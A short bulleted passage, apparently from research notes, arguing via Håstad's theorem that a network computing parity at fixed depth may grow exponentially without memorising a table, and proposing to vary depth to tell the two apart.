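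- **A limit on depth can cause rapid growth without a table.** By Håstad's theorem, even a circuit that computes parity by combining blocks grows exponentially if its number of levels is fixed. Repeating the experiment at several depths would help, because a table of complete inputs would remain about the same size when the network got more layers, while a method that was short of steps should shrink.
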